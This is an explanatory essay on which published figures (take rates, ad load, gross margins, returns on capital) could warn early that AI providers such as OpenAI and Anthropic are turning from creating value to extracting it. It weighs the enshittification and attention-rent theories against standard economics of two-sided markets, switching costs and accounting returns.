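# Numbers that could warn when an AI provider turns from creating value to extracting it

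## What extraction means and what would count as a warning

Online platforms such as app stores, marketplaces and search engines often charged users and business partners little or nothing at first, sometimes operating at a loss. Later they raised fees, showed more advertising or imposed worse terms on businesses that had come to rely on them. Critics call this a turn from creating value to extracting it, but they have mostly described it only after users and sellers had few alternatives. AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are younger, so if such a turn is coming, much of it may still lie ahead. Figures that these companies publish, or that governments could make them publish, might give early warning of it. Whether they would depends on how the companies earn their money and what counts as extraction.

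### How an AI provider earns money

The simplest source is the subscription, where a customer pays a flat monthly price for an allowance of use. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which have larger allowances, cost $100 or $200.

Software developers mostly pay by use. Their programs send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider bills for each token (a word or part of a word) sent or returned. For Sonnet 5.5, a lower-cost model, Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Sacra. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs four cents. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, may send fifty such requests to fix one software bug, which would cost $2. Anthropic earned $26.3 billion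 from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue. The rest came from subscriptions.

Advertising pays for serving people who do not subscribe. Anthropic sells no advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the company's stock market prospectus that it intends to. OpenAI does sell advertising. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described a free tier supported by advertising and commerce, alongside subscriptions and usage-based APIs. By the end of August, ChatGPT advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* puts the whole company's rate at $40 billion a year, so advertising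 accounts for only about a fortieth.

The last source, commission on sales made through the assistant, barely exists yet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported on 11 November that OpenAI had ended an earlier checkout initiative. Two days later, OpenAI announced a payment feature that lets its agents buy things with a user's approval (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases to start, so the baseline for any later commission is zero.

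An AI provider can also be the one paying in such arrangements. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported from the prospectus that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users. To that extent Anthropic is a dependent business, meaning one that reaches its customers through another company's platform or builds on it.

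### Extraction, rent and ordinary profit

Economic rent is income above what a firm would need to keep supplying its service under effective competition. What counts as rent is still disputed. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, writing on Evonomics, argues that if price defines value, then any activity that legally fetches a price counts as creating value, and unearned income passes for earned profit. The publisher Tim O'Reilly notes that her work aims to reopen the debate over value rather than defend one correct theory. A Cato Institute review of her book *The Value of Everything* summarizes its question as whether much of what passes for value creation is actually extraction.

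A regulator cannot wait for economists to settle that dispute. A narrower definition avoids most of it by comparing what customers pay and receive with what they could get elsewhere. Under this definition, value extraction means gaining revenue by using customers' or partners' inability to leave, without a matching gain in what they receive.

Suppose a small firm runs its customer service on one provider's model and spends $1,000 a month on it. The provider raises its price by 10%, although its costs and the service are unchanged and its rivals have not raised their prices. The firm stays because rewriting and retesting its software for another model would cost $5,000, which would take more than four years to recover at $100 a month. The extra $100 a month is extraction. The $5,000 is the firm's switching cost, meaning what it would lose in money, time or data by moving, and it sets a rough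 ceiling on what the provider can extract.

A high profit need not mean extraction. If the provider's model is simply better than the others, customers may pay well over its cost and still benefit, and they stay because they want to. Economists call the resulting income Schumpeterian rent, after Joseph Schumpeter. An innovator earns it until imitators catch up, and the prospect of earning it is part of why anyone innovates. A loss does not rule out extraction either, because a company can lose money overall while extracting value from the customers who cannot leave.

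A price increase is also not extraction when it only matches an increase in cost. Suppose a task costs the provider $1.00 to complete and the provider charges $2.00. If the cost rises to $1.20 and the price to $2.20, the provider has passed on exactly the increase in cost, which is a pass-through of 100%. If the price rises to $2.50 instead, the increase in cost doesn't explain the other 30 cents, which might reflect a better product or extraction.

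Costs at AI companies do swing like this. According to Sacra, computing and infrastructure absorbed about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and about 58% in the third. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. It had cut its prices, which it estimated took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. If it had raised them that autumn instead, higher costs would have been an innocent explanation.

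### Why one side often pays nothing

Many platforms serve two groups that want to reach each other, such as shoppers and shops, readers and advertisers, or users of an assistant and businesses that want to appear in the assistant. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a market as two-sided if the platform can change the volume of business by charging one side more and the other side less by the same amount.

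How a platform splits its charge between merchants and users matters only when merchants don't adjust their prices to offset the split. Suppose an assistant adds 50 cents per purchase to the merchant's bill and takes 50 cents off the user's. If the merchant can raise the price by 50 cents for those users alone, everyone ends up where they began, and only the total charge matters. If the merchant must post one price for all its customers, or doesn't find the adjustment worth the trouble, the merchant bears the extra charge and the user keeps the discount. Users then buy more through the assistant, and merchants become less keen on it.

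When the split of prices between a platform's two sides matters, the most profitable price for one side may be zero. *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*, a survey of this literature, reports as a key result that a platform may maximise profit by charging one group less than it costs to serve, or even by paying that group to take part. In an invented example, an assistant has 1,000 free users, each of whom costs $2 a month to serve and brings in $3 from advertisers, so the monthly profit is $1,000. Management expects that charging users $1 a month would make 600 of them leave. The remaining 400 would each yield $2 ($1 plus $3 minus $2), and profit would fall to $800, so management keeps the service free.

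So a free or below-cost product is evidence of neither generosity nor a trap, since either price can be good business throughout. But the same arithmetic also shows the danger. Suppose the service and its costs stay the same for a few years while users store their files, habits and personal history in the assistant. Now only 300 would leave over a $1 charge. The remaining 700 would yield $1,400, so the charge would be profitable because fewer users feel able to leave, even though the service is no better for them.

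A provider can extract more from users without charging them more money. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and the economist Ilan Strauss argue that as platforms grow, they become better able to extract rents from users, suppliers and advertisers, because their algorithms control what users see. People who use an assistant for free give the provider their attention instead of money, so for them more advertising, or a worse answer with an advertisement beside it, is equivalent to a price rise.

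### Take rate, ad load and gross margin

Three ratios recur in almost every discussion of the subject. The take rate is the share of a transaction's value that the platform keeps:

take rate = platform's charges on a sale ÷ value of the sale

The result depends on which charges are counted. For example, on a $100 sale through an online marketplace with a posted fee of 15%, the marketplace keeps $15. It also charges $3 for handling the payment, and the seller has spent $10 on advertising inside the marketplace to win the sale. The headline rate, which counts only the posted fee, is 15%. The effective rate, which counts all the charges, is (15 + 3 + 10) ÷ 100, or 28%. The seller keeps $72, which must also cover the cost of making and shipping the product.

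| On a $100 sale | Amount | Running rate |
|---|---|---|
| Posted fee | $15 | 15% (headline) |
| Payment charge | $3 | 18% |
| Advertising on the platform | $10 | 28% (effective) |

Advertising arguably doesn't belong in the effective rate, since nobody forces a seller to buy it. In *Amazon’s Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato argue for including it, on the grounds that Amazon makes a product's visibility conditional on payment. Advertising works as a fee if a seller who stops buying it drops out of sight, but it is closer to an ordinary purchase if it brings in customers who would never have come otherwise. Most real spending is presumably some of each, so 28% is an upper figure for what the platform takes without giving anything extra in return. The effective rate can also rise while the posted fee stays at 15%. If the seller had needed only $4 of advertising a few years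 earlier, the effective rate would have risen from 22% to 28%.

Ad load measures how much advertising a user meets:

ad load = number of advertisements shown ÷ units of use

Ad load is usually the number of ads per page of results for a search engine, and for an assistant it might be the number per 100 answers. An assistant that shows 12 ads across 300 answers would then have an ad load of 4. This measure leaves out size and position, so one large ad above the answer counts the same as a faint line below it.

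Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

A provider that earns $100 from its users and spends $45 on the computing that answers them has a gross margin of 55%. Gross margin subtracts only direct costs, and these are hard to separate because an AI company uses similar chips to answer customers and to train its next model. Firms differ in how much of the computing bill they count as direct. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, but subtracting that from 100% doesn't give its gross margin because, as Sacra points out, the expense includes spending beyond serving customers' requests.

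### Four tests for an indicator

A number is useful as a warning if it is a leading indicator, meaning that it changes before the harm is otherwise visible. In practice, that means before sellers have closed or users have found that they cannot get their data out. Advertising revenue is a doubtful candidate because it tends to grow after the company has made room for more advertisements, whereas ad load changes on the day the company changes the setting.

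The number also has to distinguish extraction from harmless causes. An effective take rate can rise from 22% to 28% because sellers are bidding for new customers, or because they are buying back a position on the page that they used to get for free. Distinguishing the two requires a second figure, such as the share of sales that still come from unpaid listings.

A number can serve as a warning only if outsiders can observe it. Anyone can read a posted fee or an API price. Ad load is harder to observe, though a researcher could ask an assistant a few thousand questions and count the ads. That count may still miss what real people see, because OpenAI chooses ads from the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, from the user's wider history with ChatGPT, which a fresh test account lacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI says its measures of trust and relevance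 "have remained strong" but gives no values. Social media platforms pose a similar problem. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a study of inequality among creators who earn money on the membership site Patreon, notes that platforms disclose neither creators' earnings nor how they tune their algorithms. The study compared creators affiliated with different platforms and found real differences in inequality, but could not isolate how much the algorithms contributed. O'Reilly and colleagues want regulation that requires platforms to disclose the operating metrics they use to allocate attention. Stock market rules already require listed companies to disclose some financial figures. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and must now report to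 investors regularly.

Finally, the number has to be hard to manipulate, and selective but accurate reporting is a bigger worry than outright falsehood. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported both an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out pay in company shares and non-cash charitable contributions. Similarly, a platform can keep its take rate looking steady by holding its posted fee at 15% for years and collecting the increase through advertising. Once a regulator starts watching a figure, the company has another reason to move the charge somewhere else, so a total is usually safer to track than any of its parts.

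Some critics argue that platforms become extractive in a recognisable sequence, and that each step shows up in the platforms' own operating figures. Sceptics reply that fees, advertising and margins also rise in healthy businesses, so a rise alone is weak evidence of extraction. Others care less about price than about whether customers can leave, because a provider has little power to extract from customers who are free to go. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

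## The view that platforms turn extractive in a sequence their own numbers reveal

### Users first, then business customers, then the platform

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian writer and activist, coined the word "enshittification" for the decline of online platforms. *Tiktok's enshittification*, a January 2023 post on his blog Pluralistic, describes the stages. Platforms are good to their users at first, then treat them worse to please business customers. Once the business customers depend on them too, the platforms abuse those customers "to claw back all the value for themselves", and then the platforms die.

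Cory Doctorow uses Facebook as the case study in a lecture he published on Pluralistic (2024). Once Facebook had many users who could not easily leave, it used their data to target advertisements at them, according to Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025). It also put excerpts from publishers' articles into the feeds of people who had not asked for them. These changes made the feed worse for users but benefited advertisers and publishers.

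*Big Tech's "attention rents"* (2023), another blog post by Doctorow, describes what happened to the publishers next. At first Facebook recommended short excerpts widely, which sent millions of readers to the publishers' own sites. Later it favoured longer excerpts and finally whole articles, which left readers little reason to click through. When publishers pulled back, Facebook sent them more traffic until they returned. Eventually it charged them to reach their own subscribers.

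Facebook could have measured each of these steps. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 followers on a social network, and its average post reaches 30,000 of them for free. If that falls to 5,000 while the newspaper posts much the same things, and the network starts selling the lost reach, the newspaper is paying for what it used to get free. The drop in free reach would have come before the newspaper's accounts showed any damage.

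An average can hide this change, however. According to Doctorow, Uber offers higher pay to drivers who turn down many rides than to drivers who accept everything, and it lowers its offers as a driver becomes less choosy. Suppose two drivers each earn $12 for a ride, and a year later the choosy one earns $14 and the one who accepts every ride earns $10. The average is still $12, so a company that published only its average would not reveal that either driver's pay had changed.

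Doctorow argues that platforms can turn extractive when their customers have nowhere else to go and regulators don't intervene. Software lets a company change its terms instantly and for one person at a time, which he calls "twiddling". Companies also block ad blockers and alternative apps that could let users undo some of these changes.

He thinks advertisers lose too. His evidence is that Procter & Gamble cut its targeted advertising from $100 million a year to nothing without losing any sales. That is weak support for a general claim, since a company with well-known brands probably gains less from advertising than a small seller does.

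### How control of a ranking becomes revenue

Doctorow's stages don't show how a company can make a free service worse and earn more from it. O'Reilly and colleagues explain this with their theory of algorithmic attention rents. They developed it for platforms funded by advertising, but think it applies to other online businesses too.

The theory starts from the political scientist Herbert Simon's 1971 point that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Search engines, shops and social feeds save users attention by ranking things for them. If the top results are usually good, users learn to trust them and stop checking further down. The company that controls the ranking then largely controls what people read and buy.

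Suppose a shopper searches a marketplace for a kettle. The marketplace's ranking, which weighs price, reviews and past sales, puts kettle A first and kettle F ninth, but F's seller pays to appear at the top. The shopper now either spends time scrolling past F or buys a worse kettle. This loss of time or quality is an attention rent. A's seller then loses sales and pays $2 per sale to get back to first place. O'Reilly and colleagues call this payment a pecuniary rent because the platform has turned its control of attention into money. If the seller adds some of the $2 to the kettle's price, the shopper loses money as well.

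In a study of Amazon's sponsored results, O'Reilly and colleagues measured the effect by counting how many places an advertised product rises above its position in the ordinary ranking. In the kettle example, F rises eight places. Once A's seller outbids F's, the best kettle is first again and the top product has risen no places, but the marketplace collects $2 on each sale. A regulator who watched only the ranking would conclude that the marketplace had improved, so the count is useful only alongside what sellers spend on advertising.

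The usual reply is that "competition is just a click away": users can easily search elsewhere, so they will leave if the results get worse. Strauss and colleagues answer that this assumes users can tell when results get worse. People rely on a ranking because they cannot compare hundreds of products themselves, so they may keep clicking on inferior results at the top. This is persuasive when the top result is a kettle slightly worse or more expensive than the best one, but less so when the results are so bad that shoppers return what they bought.

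A company may also drift into extraction without planning it. Platforms test changes with A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to two groups of users. In *The algorithm and its discontents* (2024), Mazzucato and Strauss point out that such a test can show that more advertisements raise profit without driving many users away, and still miss the effect on people who never join. They also describe a team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which found in 2020 that sending fewer intrusive notifications would increase both app use and satisfaction over a year, although the short-term effects were sharply different. Extraction of this kind may not be profitable in the long run, and the company's own year-long tests would presumably be among the first places to show that.

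### Rising tide rents and robber baron rents

An innovator's high profit and a monopolist's can look the same in the accounts. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, separates them by where the income comes from. A rising tide rent, which is close to Schumpeterian rent, is the extra income a company earns while its innovation also creates value for customers, suppliers and even competitors. A robber baron rent comes from power. O'Reilly compares it to a local baron sending troops to collect his share of the harvest from farmers who could not refuse. The modern version is a platform on which sellers must pay or "effectively disappear from search".

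He thinks a company can move from rising tide rents to robber baron rents, and that slower growth sets off the change. The share of American adults who use the internet rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, then was 83% in both 2013 and 2014. Advertising began to dominate Google's results around 2011, and Amazon launched its marketplace advertising business in 2016. With fewer new users to win, the companies had to earn more from the ones they had.

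If O'Reilly is right, slowing user growth would be a leading indicator of extraction, and surveys already measure it. But the dates fit his view only loosely, because Google's advertising began to spread while internet use was still rising. Two or three companies are also too few to establish that slowing growth triggers extraction.

He finds further signs in Amazon's published results. In the last quarter of 2023, its revenue from online sales was 9% higher than a year earlier, while its revenue from services to outside sellers was 20% higher and its advertising revenue 27% higher. The theory predicts that charges will grow faster than sales. But the gap would also appear if sellers were buying more warehousing and delivery services. The take rate can't be calculated from these three figures because they don't include the value of what the outside sellers sold.

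### A low price first and a high one later

Economists have a simpler explanation for why a bargain often comes before a high price. Customers who would find it hard to leave give the seller power over the price, so sellers compete for that power in advance through introductory offers and price wars. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) briefly introduces this research, and Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) surveys it at length.

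Suppose several identical providers sell a service for two years, and serving one customer costs $10 a year. After the first year, switching providers costs a customer $4. In the second year, rivals offer newcomers the service at cost, $10, because there is no third year to recover a discount. Switching would therefore cost the customer $14, so the current provider can charge up to $14 without losing them, for a profit of $4. Every provider can foresee this in the first year and is willing to lose up to $4 to win the customer, so competition pushes the first-year price down to $6.

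The price then rises from $6 to $14 with no change in cost or service. Over the two years the customer pays $20 for a service that costs $20 to provide, so the provider's lifetime profit is zero. The second-year price is $4 above cost, which would look like extraction to anyone who saw only that year, since the customer pays the extra only to avoid the cost of moving. But the customer already received that $4 as a discount in the first year. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this kind of early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer.

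That result depends on strong competition in the first year and on providers correctly judging the cost of moving. If only one or two companies can offer a good service at first, the first-year price might fall only to $9, and the provider would earn $3 in rent over the two years. If early competition is strong but the cost of moving turns out to be $9, because the customer has built more on the service than anyone expected, the provider can charge $19 in the second year and earn $5 in rent overall.

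| Case | First-year price | Second-year price | Profit over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong early competition | $6 | $14 | $0 |
| Weak early competition | $9 | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of moving grows unexpectedly to $9 | $6 | $19 | $5 |

The price rises by 133% in the case with no rent and by only 56% when early competition is weak, so a larger increase can come with less rent. It helps to know how far the early price was below cost. The more a provider lost on its new customers, the more it has probably already given them in return for the later price.

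On a two-sided platform, one group can also get the early discount while another pays the later charge. If shoppers got the discount and sellers pay the later fees, the platform may earn no rent over its lifetime and still extract value from sellers who cannot leave. Doctorow's sequence fits this case best, because in it users benefit early and business customers pay at the end.

### Why AI providers might follow

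O'Reilly expects AI companies to turn against their users and suppliers as today's technology giants did, because they face the same financial incentives. Investors reward fast growth in revenue and profit and punish any slowdown, and executives take much of their pay in company shares. If AI companies began to change a model's training or objectives to benefit themselves, he writes, "we should be able to see it in the numbers", provided they had to publish the measures they use to run the business.

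Since he wrote that in April 2024, OpenAI has begun to sell advertising and Anthropic has listed its shares. Neither step is itself extraction, but each brings the company closer to the conditions he described. His argument also implies that the risky period comes after growth slows and the market consolidates, which could happen earlier for consumer assistants than for business software.

Mazzucato (2025) lists ways AI companies could extract value, such as charging for access to essential information, for privacy or safety online, for freedom from advertising, or for a small business's basic listing in search results. The price of an ad-free plan is easy to track, but offering one alongside a free service with ads is also an ordinary way to fund the free service. A charge for listings would be more worrying and harder to spot, because an assistant that recommends only one or two products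 doesn't show a full ranking in which a researcher could measure how far an advertiser has risen.

At the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Strauss and O'Reilly have since turned to studying AI companies. In June 2025, they and three colleagues published a working paper on how AI search systems credit their sources. Websites that supply material for an assistant's answers are in a similar position to the publishers that supplied Facebook's feed.

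In 2026, Doctorow himself emphasised AI investment and its effects on work rather than the sequence in which platforms turn extractive. Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) summarise his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* as arguing that the most important thing about the AI boom is the investment bubble and the new working arrangements that companies are building on it. In August, he wrote on Pluralistic (2026) that investors can put money into AI without believing in it, as long as they believe someone can sell it to bosses, who will find out whether it works after they have dismissed their staff.

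According to The New Daily's *Who decided Artificial Intelligence was inevitable?* (2026), he also argues that companies such as OpenAI lose money on every question, so their losses grow with use. This does not fit Anthropic's accounts, in which total spending on computing and infrastructure is well below revenue, so on average its customers pay more than the computing for their requests costs. The claim is more plausible for free ChatGPT users, whose questions cost money and bring in only advertising revenue.

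Even where platforms follow this sequence, the two-year example also predicts a loss on early customers when competition is strong. If the bubble burst and left only one or two providers, new customers would no longer benefit from that competition, and existing ones could face higher prices and have fewer alternatives.

### The platforms nobody wrote about

The evidence for the sequence comes from platforms that critics already thought had declined. According to a review in Overland, Doctorow's book presents four case studies: Facebook, Amazon, the iPhone and Twitter. O'Reilly relies on Google, Amazon and Meta. Choosing cases this way leaves out platforms that treated everyone fairly for twenty years and platforms that failed before they locked anybody in. The cases therefore show that the sequence happens, and how, but not how often.

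In 2023 Doctorow called the decline of platforms "seemingly inevitable", but a podcast summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute reports that he traces it to regulation. He rejects the idea that users put up with worse service simply because they value the platform. If regulation is the cause, platforms should decline less often where rivals are stronger and rules stricter, and researchers could check that without relying on cases he chose.

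The final stage has the least support, since Facebook, Amazon and the iPhone have not died. O'Reilly cites as precedents IBM's dominance in mainframe computers and Microsoft's in personal computers, both of which weakened. He predicts that Amazon's customers will turn away "sooner or later" unless it changes course, but he gives no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

Selection matters even more when someone wants to use a number as a warning. Suppose a researcher followed 100 platforms from their launch, and 20 became extractive. Ad load had risen sharply a few years earlier on 18 of those 20, but it had also risen sharply on 40 of the other 80. Of the 58 platforms with a sharp rise, 18, or 31%, became extractive, compared with 20% of all the platforms. The rise would be a reason to look more closely at a company, but not much more. Someone who studied only the 20 extractive platforms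 would see that the rise came first in 90% of cases and think it was an excellent warning.

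## The view that rising fees, ads and margins can be ordinary business

Long before anyone sold access to an AI model, economists had worked out most of the ordinary reasons why fees, advertising and margins rise.

### A higher fee on one side can lower the price on the other

Rochet and Tirole describe a "topsy-turvy principle" in two-sided markets. When a platform can charge one side more, each customer on the other side becomes more valuable to it, so it has a reason to attract those customers with a lower price.

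Suppose an assistant costs $4 a month per user to run. It would have 1,000 users if it were free, and it loses 100 for every dollar added to the monthly price. Businesses pay the provider $2 a month for each user they can reach. The most profitable price for users is then $6, which leaves 400 users and a profit of $1,600. Later the advertising gets better at finding buyers, so businesses will pay $6 per user. The most profitable price for users falls to $4, the number of users rises to 600, and profit rises to $3,600. Someone who tracked only the fee on businesses would see it triple and miss the benefit to users.

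But the platform passed on only half of the extra $4 to users and kept the rest. It used to collect $8 per user from the two sides together and now collects $10, while its cost is still $4. If several equally good assistants had competed for these users, the total collected would have stayed close to the $4 cost and users would have received nearly all of the increase.

Market power therefore affects the total more directly than the split. For a monopoly platform that charges by the transaction, Rochet and Tirole derive the same rule that applies to an ordinary monopolist:

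(total price − cost) ÷ total price = 1 ÷ η

Here η is the percentage of transactions the platform loses when its total price rises by 1%. If η is 4 and the platform's cost per transaction is $3, it charges $4 in total. How it divides the $4 between the two sides depends on how each responds to price. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) observes that console makers earn their money from game developers and treat players as a loss leader, while operating system sellers do the reverse.

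Competition between platforms may not bring down the fee on businesses either. Rochet and Tirole work through a case with two identical platforms, where people on one side use both and people on the other side each join only one. Suppose each user keeps to a single AI assistant and a shop sells through both. The shop gains $5 from each sale, and handling a sale costs the assistant $1. Since the shop can reach that user only through that assistant, the assistant can charge it the full $5. But the two assistants also compete for users, and they end up giving away the remaining $4 in discounts or better service, so neither makes a profit.

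A platform can therefore charge a very high fee without making any profit, though the shop still has to pay it. The shop is better off if users keep two assistants, because it can then drop the more expensive one. Rochet and Tirole give the example of payment cards. When Visa cuts its charge to merchants, they become more willing to refuse American Express, as long as many American Express customers also carry a Visa card.

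### Advertising as a sign of success

The marketing scholars Proserpio and Wilbur argued in 2025 that advertising is "an emergent property of successful platforms". As a platform adds products, users find it harder to search, so prominent positions become valuable and the platform starts to sell them. Netflix's chief executive ruled out advertising in 2015, and the company introduced it in 2022. Google's founders warned in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users.

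Proserpio and Wilbur cite research in which showing fewer ads on a search engine led people to use it less, presumably because some people who search for a product want to see who sells it. But ads that interrupt people who aren't shopping drive some of them away.

OpenAI describes its ads as a way to fund free access, but ads still bring in such a small share of its revenue that most of the money for serving free users presumably comes from elsewhere.

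If nearly every successful platform eventually sells advertising, the fact that a platform has started selling it does little to predict whether it will exploit its users. But Proserpio and Wilbur's three main examples are all large successes, so their evidence has the same selection problem as Doctorow's. They also accept that advertising can become a prisoner's dilemma. If every hotel in a town pays for a higher position, the hotels may end up in their original order with less money, and only the platform gains.

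They have at least made a testable prediction. Airbnb does not sell advertising, and Wilbur has promised $5,000 to a charity of Proserpio's choice if, by March 2030, Airbnb's annual revenue growth has fallen below 5% and it still doesn't sell ads.

### Why large fixed costs require high margins

An AI provider spends heavily on training a model before it can sell any answers. This fixed cost stays the same however many customers use the model. Suppose a provider has revenue of $10 billion and spends $4 billion on serving customers and $6 billion on training. Its gross margin is 60%, because gross margin leaves out training, but its profit is zero. If it cut its prices to the cost of serving customers, it would lose $6 billion.

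If the next model costs $9 billion to train and serving costs stay at $4 billion, the provider needs $13 billion in revenue to break even, which is a gross margin of 69%. The margin has risen by nine percentage points and the company still makes no profit. Growth in the number of customers lowers the break-even margin. If the number doubles, serving costs rise to $8 billion, and with training still at $6 billion the provider can break even on $14 billion, a margin of 43%. So a gross margin that stays at 60% while the business doubles in size needs an explanation, which may be higher spending on training.

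Google's cloud business shows how far a margin can rise for a company that is catching up. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined it in *Appendix E* of its July 2025 decision on cloud computing. Google Cloud's operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administration, rose from −74% in 2018 to 14% in 2024. Google had only 5–10% of UK revenue in this market in 2024, so the most likely explanation is that its revenue had caught up with its fixed costs. A small part of the improvement came from accounting. In 2023 Google decided that its servers would last six years instead of four, which changed its 2022 margin from −11% to −7%.

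Sceptics also argue that rivals stop providers from charging much more than they need to. Bork and Sidak (2013) argue in *The Misuse of Profit Margins to Infer Market Power* that high margins are consistent with a dynamically competitive market when companies must make large sunk investments. AI seems to fit this description, since a rival can overtake an expensive model within months. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 also fit the sceptics' view, because a company whose customers could not leave would have had less reason to cut prices.

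### Whether accounts can reveal a monopoly

Fisher and McGowan (1983) argued in *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits* that a high return on investment in published accounts cannot show monopoly profits, even though, unlike a margin, it takes the cost of the investment into account. The true return on a project, which economists call the internal rate of return, is the interest rate at which its earnings exactly repay the money invested. Accounts instead divide one year's profit by the book value of the company's assets, which depends on how accountants spread the cost of each asset over time.

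Suppose a model costs $100 million to train. After serving costs, it brings in $60 million at the end of the first year and $72 million at the end of the second, and then it is obsolete. Its internal rate of return is 20%. (A $100 million loan at 20% grows to $120 million, falls to $60 million after the first payment, and grows to $72 million by the second.) If the accounts spread the training cost evenly over the two years, profit is $10 million on $100 million of assets in the first year, a 10% return, and $22 million on the remaining $50 million in the second, a 44% return.

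A company with several models of different ages has the same problem, and its growth rate matters. Suppose it spent $50 million on such models last year and $100 million this year, and will spend $100 million again next year.

| $ million | This year, spending doubles | Next year, spending is flat |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the new model | 60 | 60 |
| Earnings from the previous model | 36 | 72 |
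| Training cost | 100 | 100 |
| Profit if accounts deduct training at once | −4 | 32 |
| Profit if accounts spread training over two years | 21 | 32 |
| Return on book value, with training spread | 16.8% | 21.3% |

If every model earns the same 20% and customers' terms never change, a company can still go from a loss to a healthy profit because its spending has stopped growing. O'Reilly expects platforms to start extracting value when their growth slows. But the profits of a company that isn't extracting value could also rise then, so a jump in profit after a slowdown cannot confirm his theory.

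Long and Ravenscraft (1983), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, soon replied in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data* that Fisher and McGowan had chosen unusual examples. Most of these used an accounting method that deducts more of an asset's cost in its early years. In a 1975 survey of 472 large manufacturers, companies used that method for about 9% of assets and spread the cost evenly for about 80%. In one set of Fisher and McGowan's examples, the reported return was up to 10.9 percentage points away from a true return of 15%. With costs spread evenly and a more typical true return of 7.8%, the largest error was 1.8 points.

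Long and Ravenscraft also cited a 1971 study of nine industries where accounting and true returns seemed likely to differ widely. The correlation between the two was still 0.79. Errors of this size make a comparison of hundreds of companies less precise, but they need not reverse its result. Long and Ravenscraft conceded that anyone relying on a single company's figure must check it, and that the gap between accounting and true returns is large in industries such as pharmaceuticals. An AI developer spends heavily on research before it has anything to sell, so it has more in common with a drug company than with a typical manufacturer of the 1970s, and Fisher and McGowan's argument is the stronger one for AI.

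Long and Ravenscraft preferred to detect monopoly using profit as a share of sales. Fisher (1987) replied in *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power* that this ratio is unreliable, again because of how accounts value capital.

Competition authorities have continued to use returns on capital, with adjustments. The CMA's *Appendix C*, published in June 2025 during its investigation of Google search, divides operating profit by the capital the business employs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, averaged a 38% return over ten years, while its cost of capital, the return investors require for taking the risk, was 10–15%. To deal with the accounting problem, the CMA treated a further 10–20% of annual research spending as an investment lasting five years, which reduced the 2024 return from 42% to 40%.

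This adjustment is small, but a much larger one gives a similar answer. Google's main division earned $110.7 billion in 2024 on $265.5 billion of assets, after the CMA charged all the group's shared costs to it. Adding the entire $134 billion the group spent on research from 2022 to 2024 to those assets, and leaving profit unchanged, still gives a return of about 28%. Fisher and McGowan's objection is therefore unlikely to explain Google's profits, unless the company's research pays off over a much longer period. The same adjustment would matter far more for a young AI company, whose training costs are large compared with its profits.

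Even an accurate measure of a company's return doesn't show why the company earns it. In *Profitability Measures and Competition Law*, Grout and Zalewska (2006) argue that profitability measures can show whether a company earns more than the minimum it needs, but are much less useful for answering the question that matters in competition law. The CMA partly agrees. It says that a return above the cost of capital doesn't by itself indicate market power, because an innovator may earn one while its advantage lasts. It therefore considers how large the gap is and how long it persists.

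### Evidence that would count against this view

If high profits are the temporary reward for a good product, they should attract rivals and then shrink. In *Competition and the Rate of Return*, Stigler (1963) wrote that competition pushes returns towards equality across industries, and called this the most important proposition in economic theory. If a company keeps earning far more than its cost of capital after serious rivals have arrived, that is evidence against the view that its profits are ordinary business.

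Amazon Web Services (AWS) began selling cloud services in 2006. Microsoft, Google and IBM followed in 2008 and Oracle in 2016. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that AWS has still earned a return on capital above 20% every year since 2016, against a cost of capital of 10–14%. Its operating margin stayed between 25% and 30% from 2017 to 2023, then rose to 37% in 2024. Google Cloud's margin was also rising, but from a heavy loss, whereas AWS was already earning well above its cost of capital. This evidence weakens the view that AWS's rising margin is ordinary business, but doesn't rule it out, because AWS may simply have been better than its rivals.

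Evidence from returns also takes a long time to accumulate. The CMA did not calculate a return for Google Cloud, partly because Google Cloud could have earned more than its cost of capital for 18 months at most. Anthropic reported an operating loss for the first half of 2026, so it may be years before anyone can apply this test to the company.

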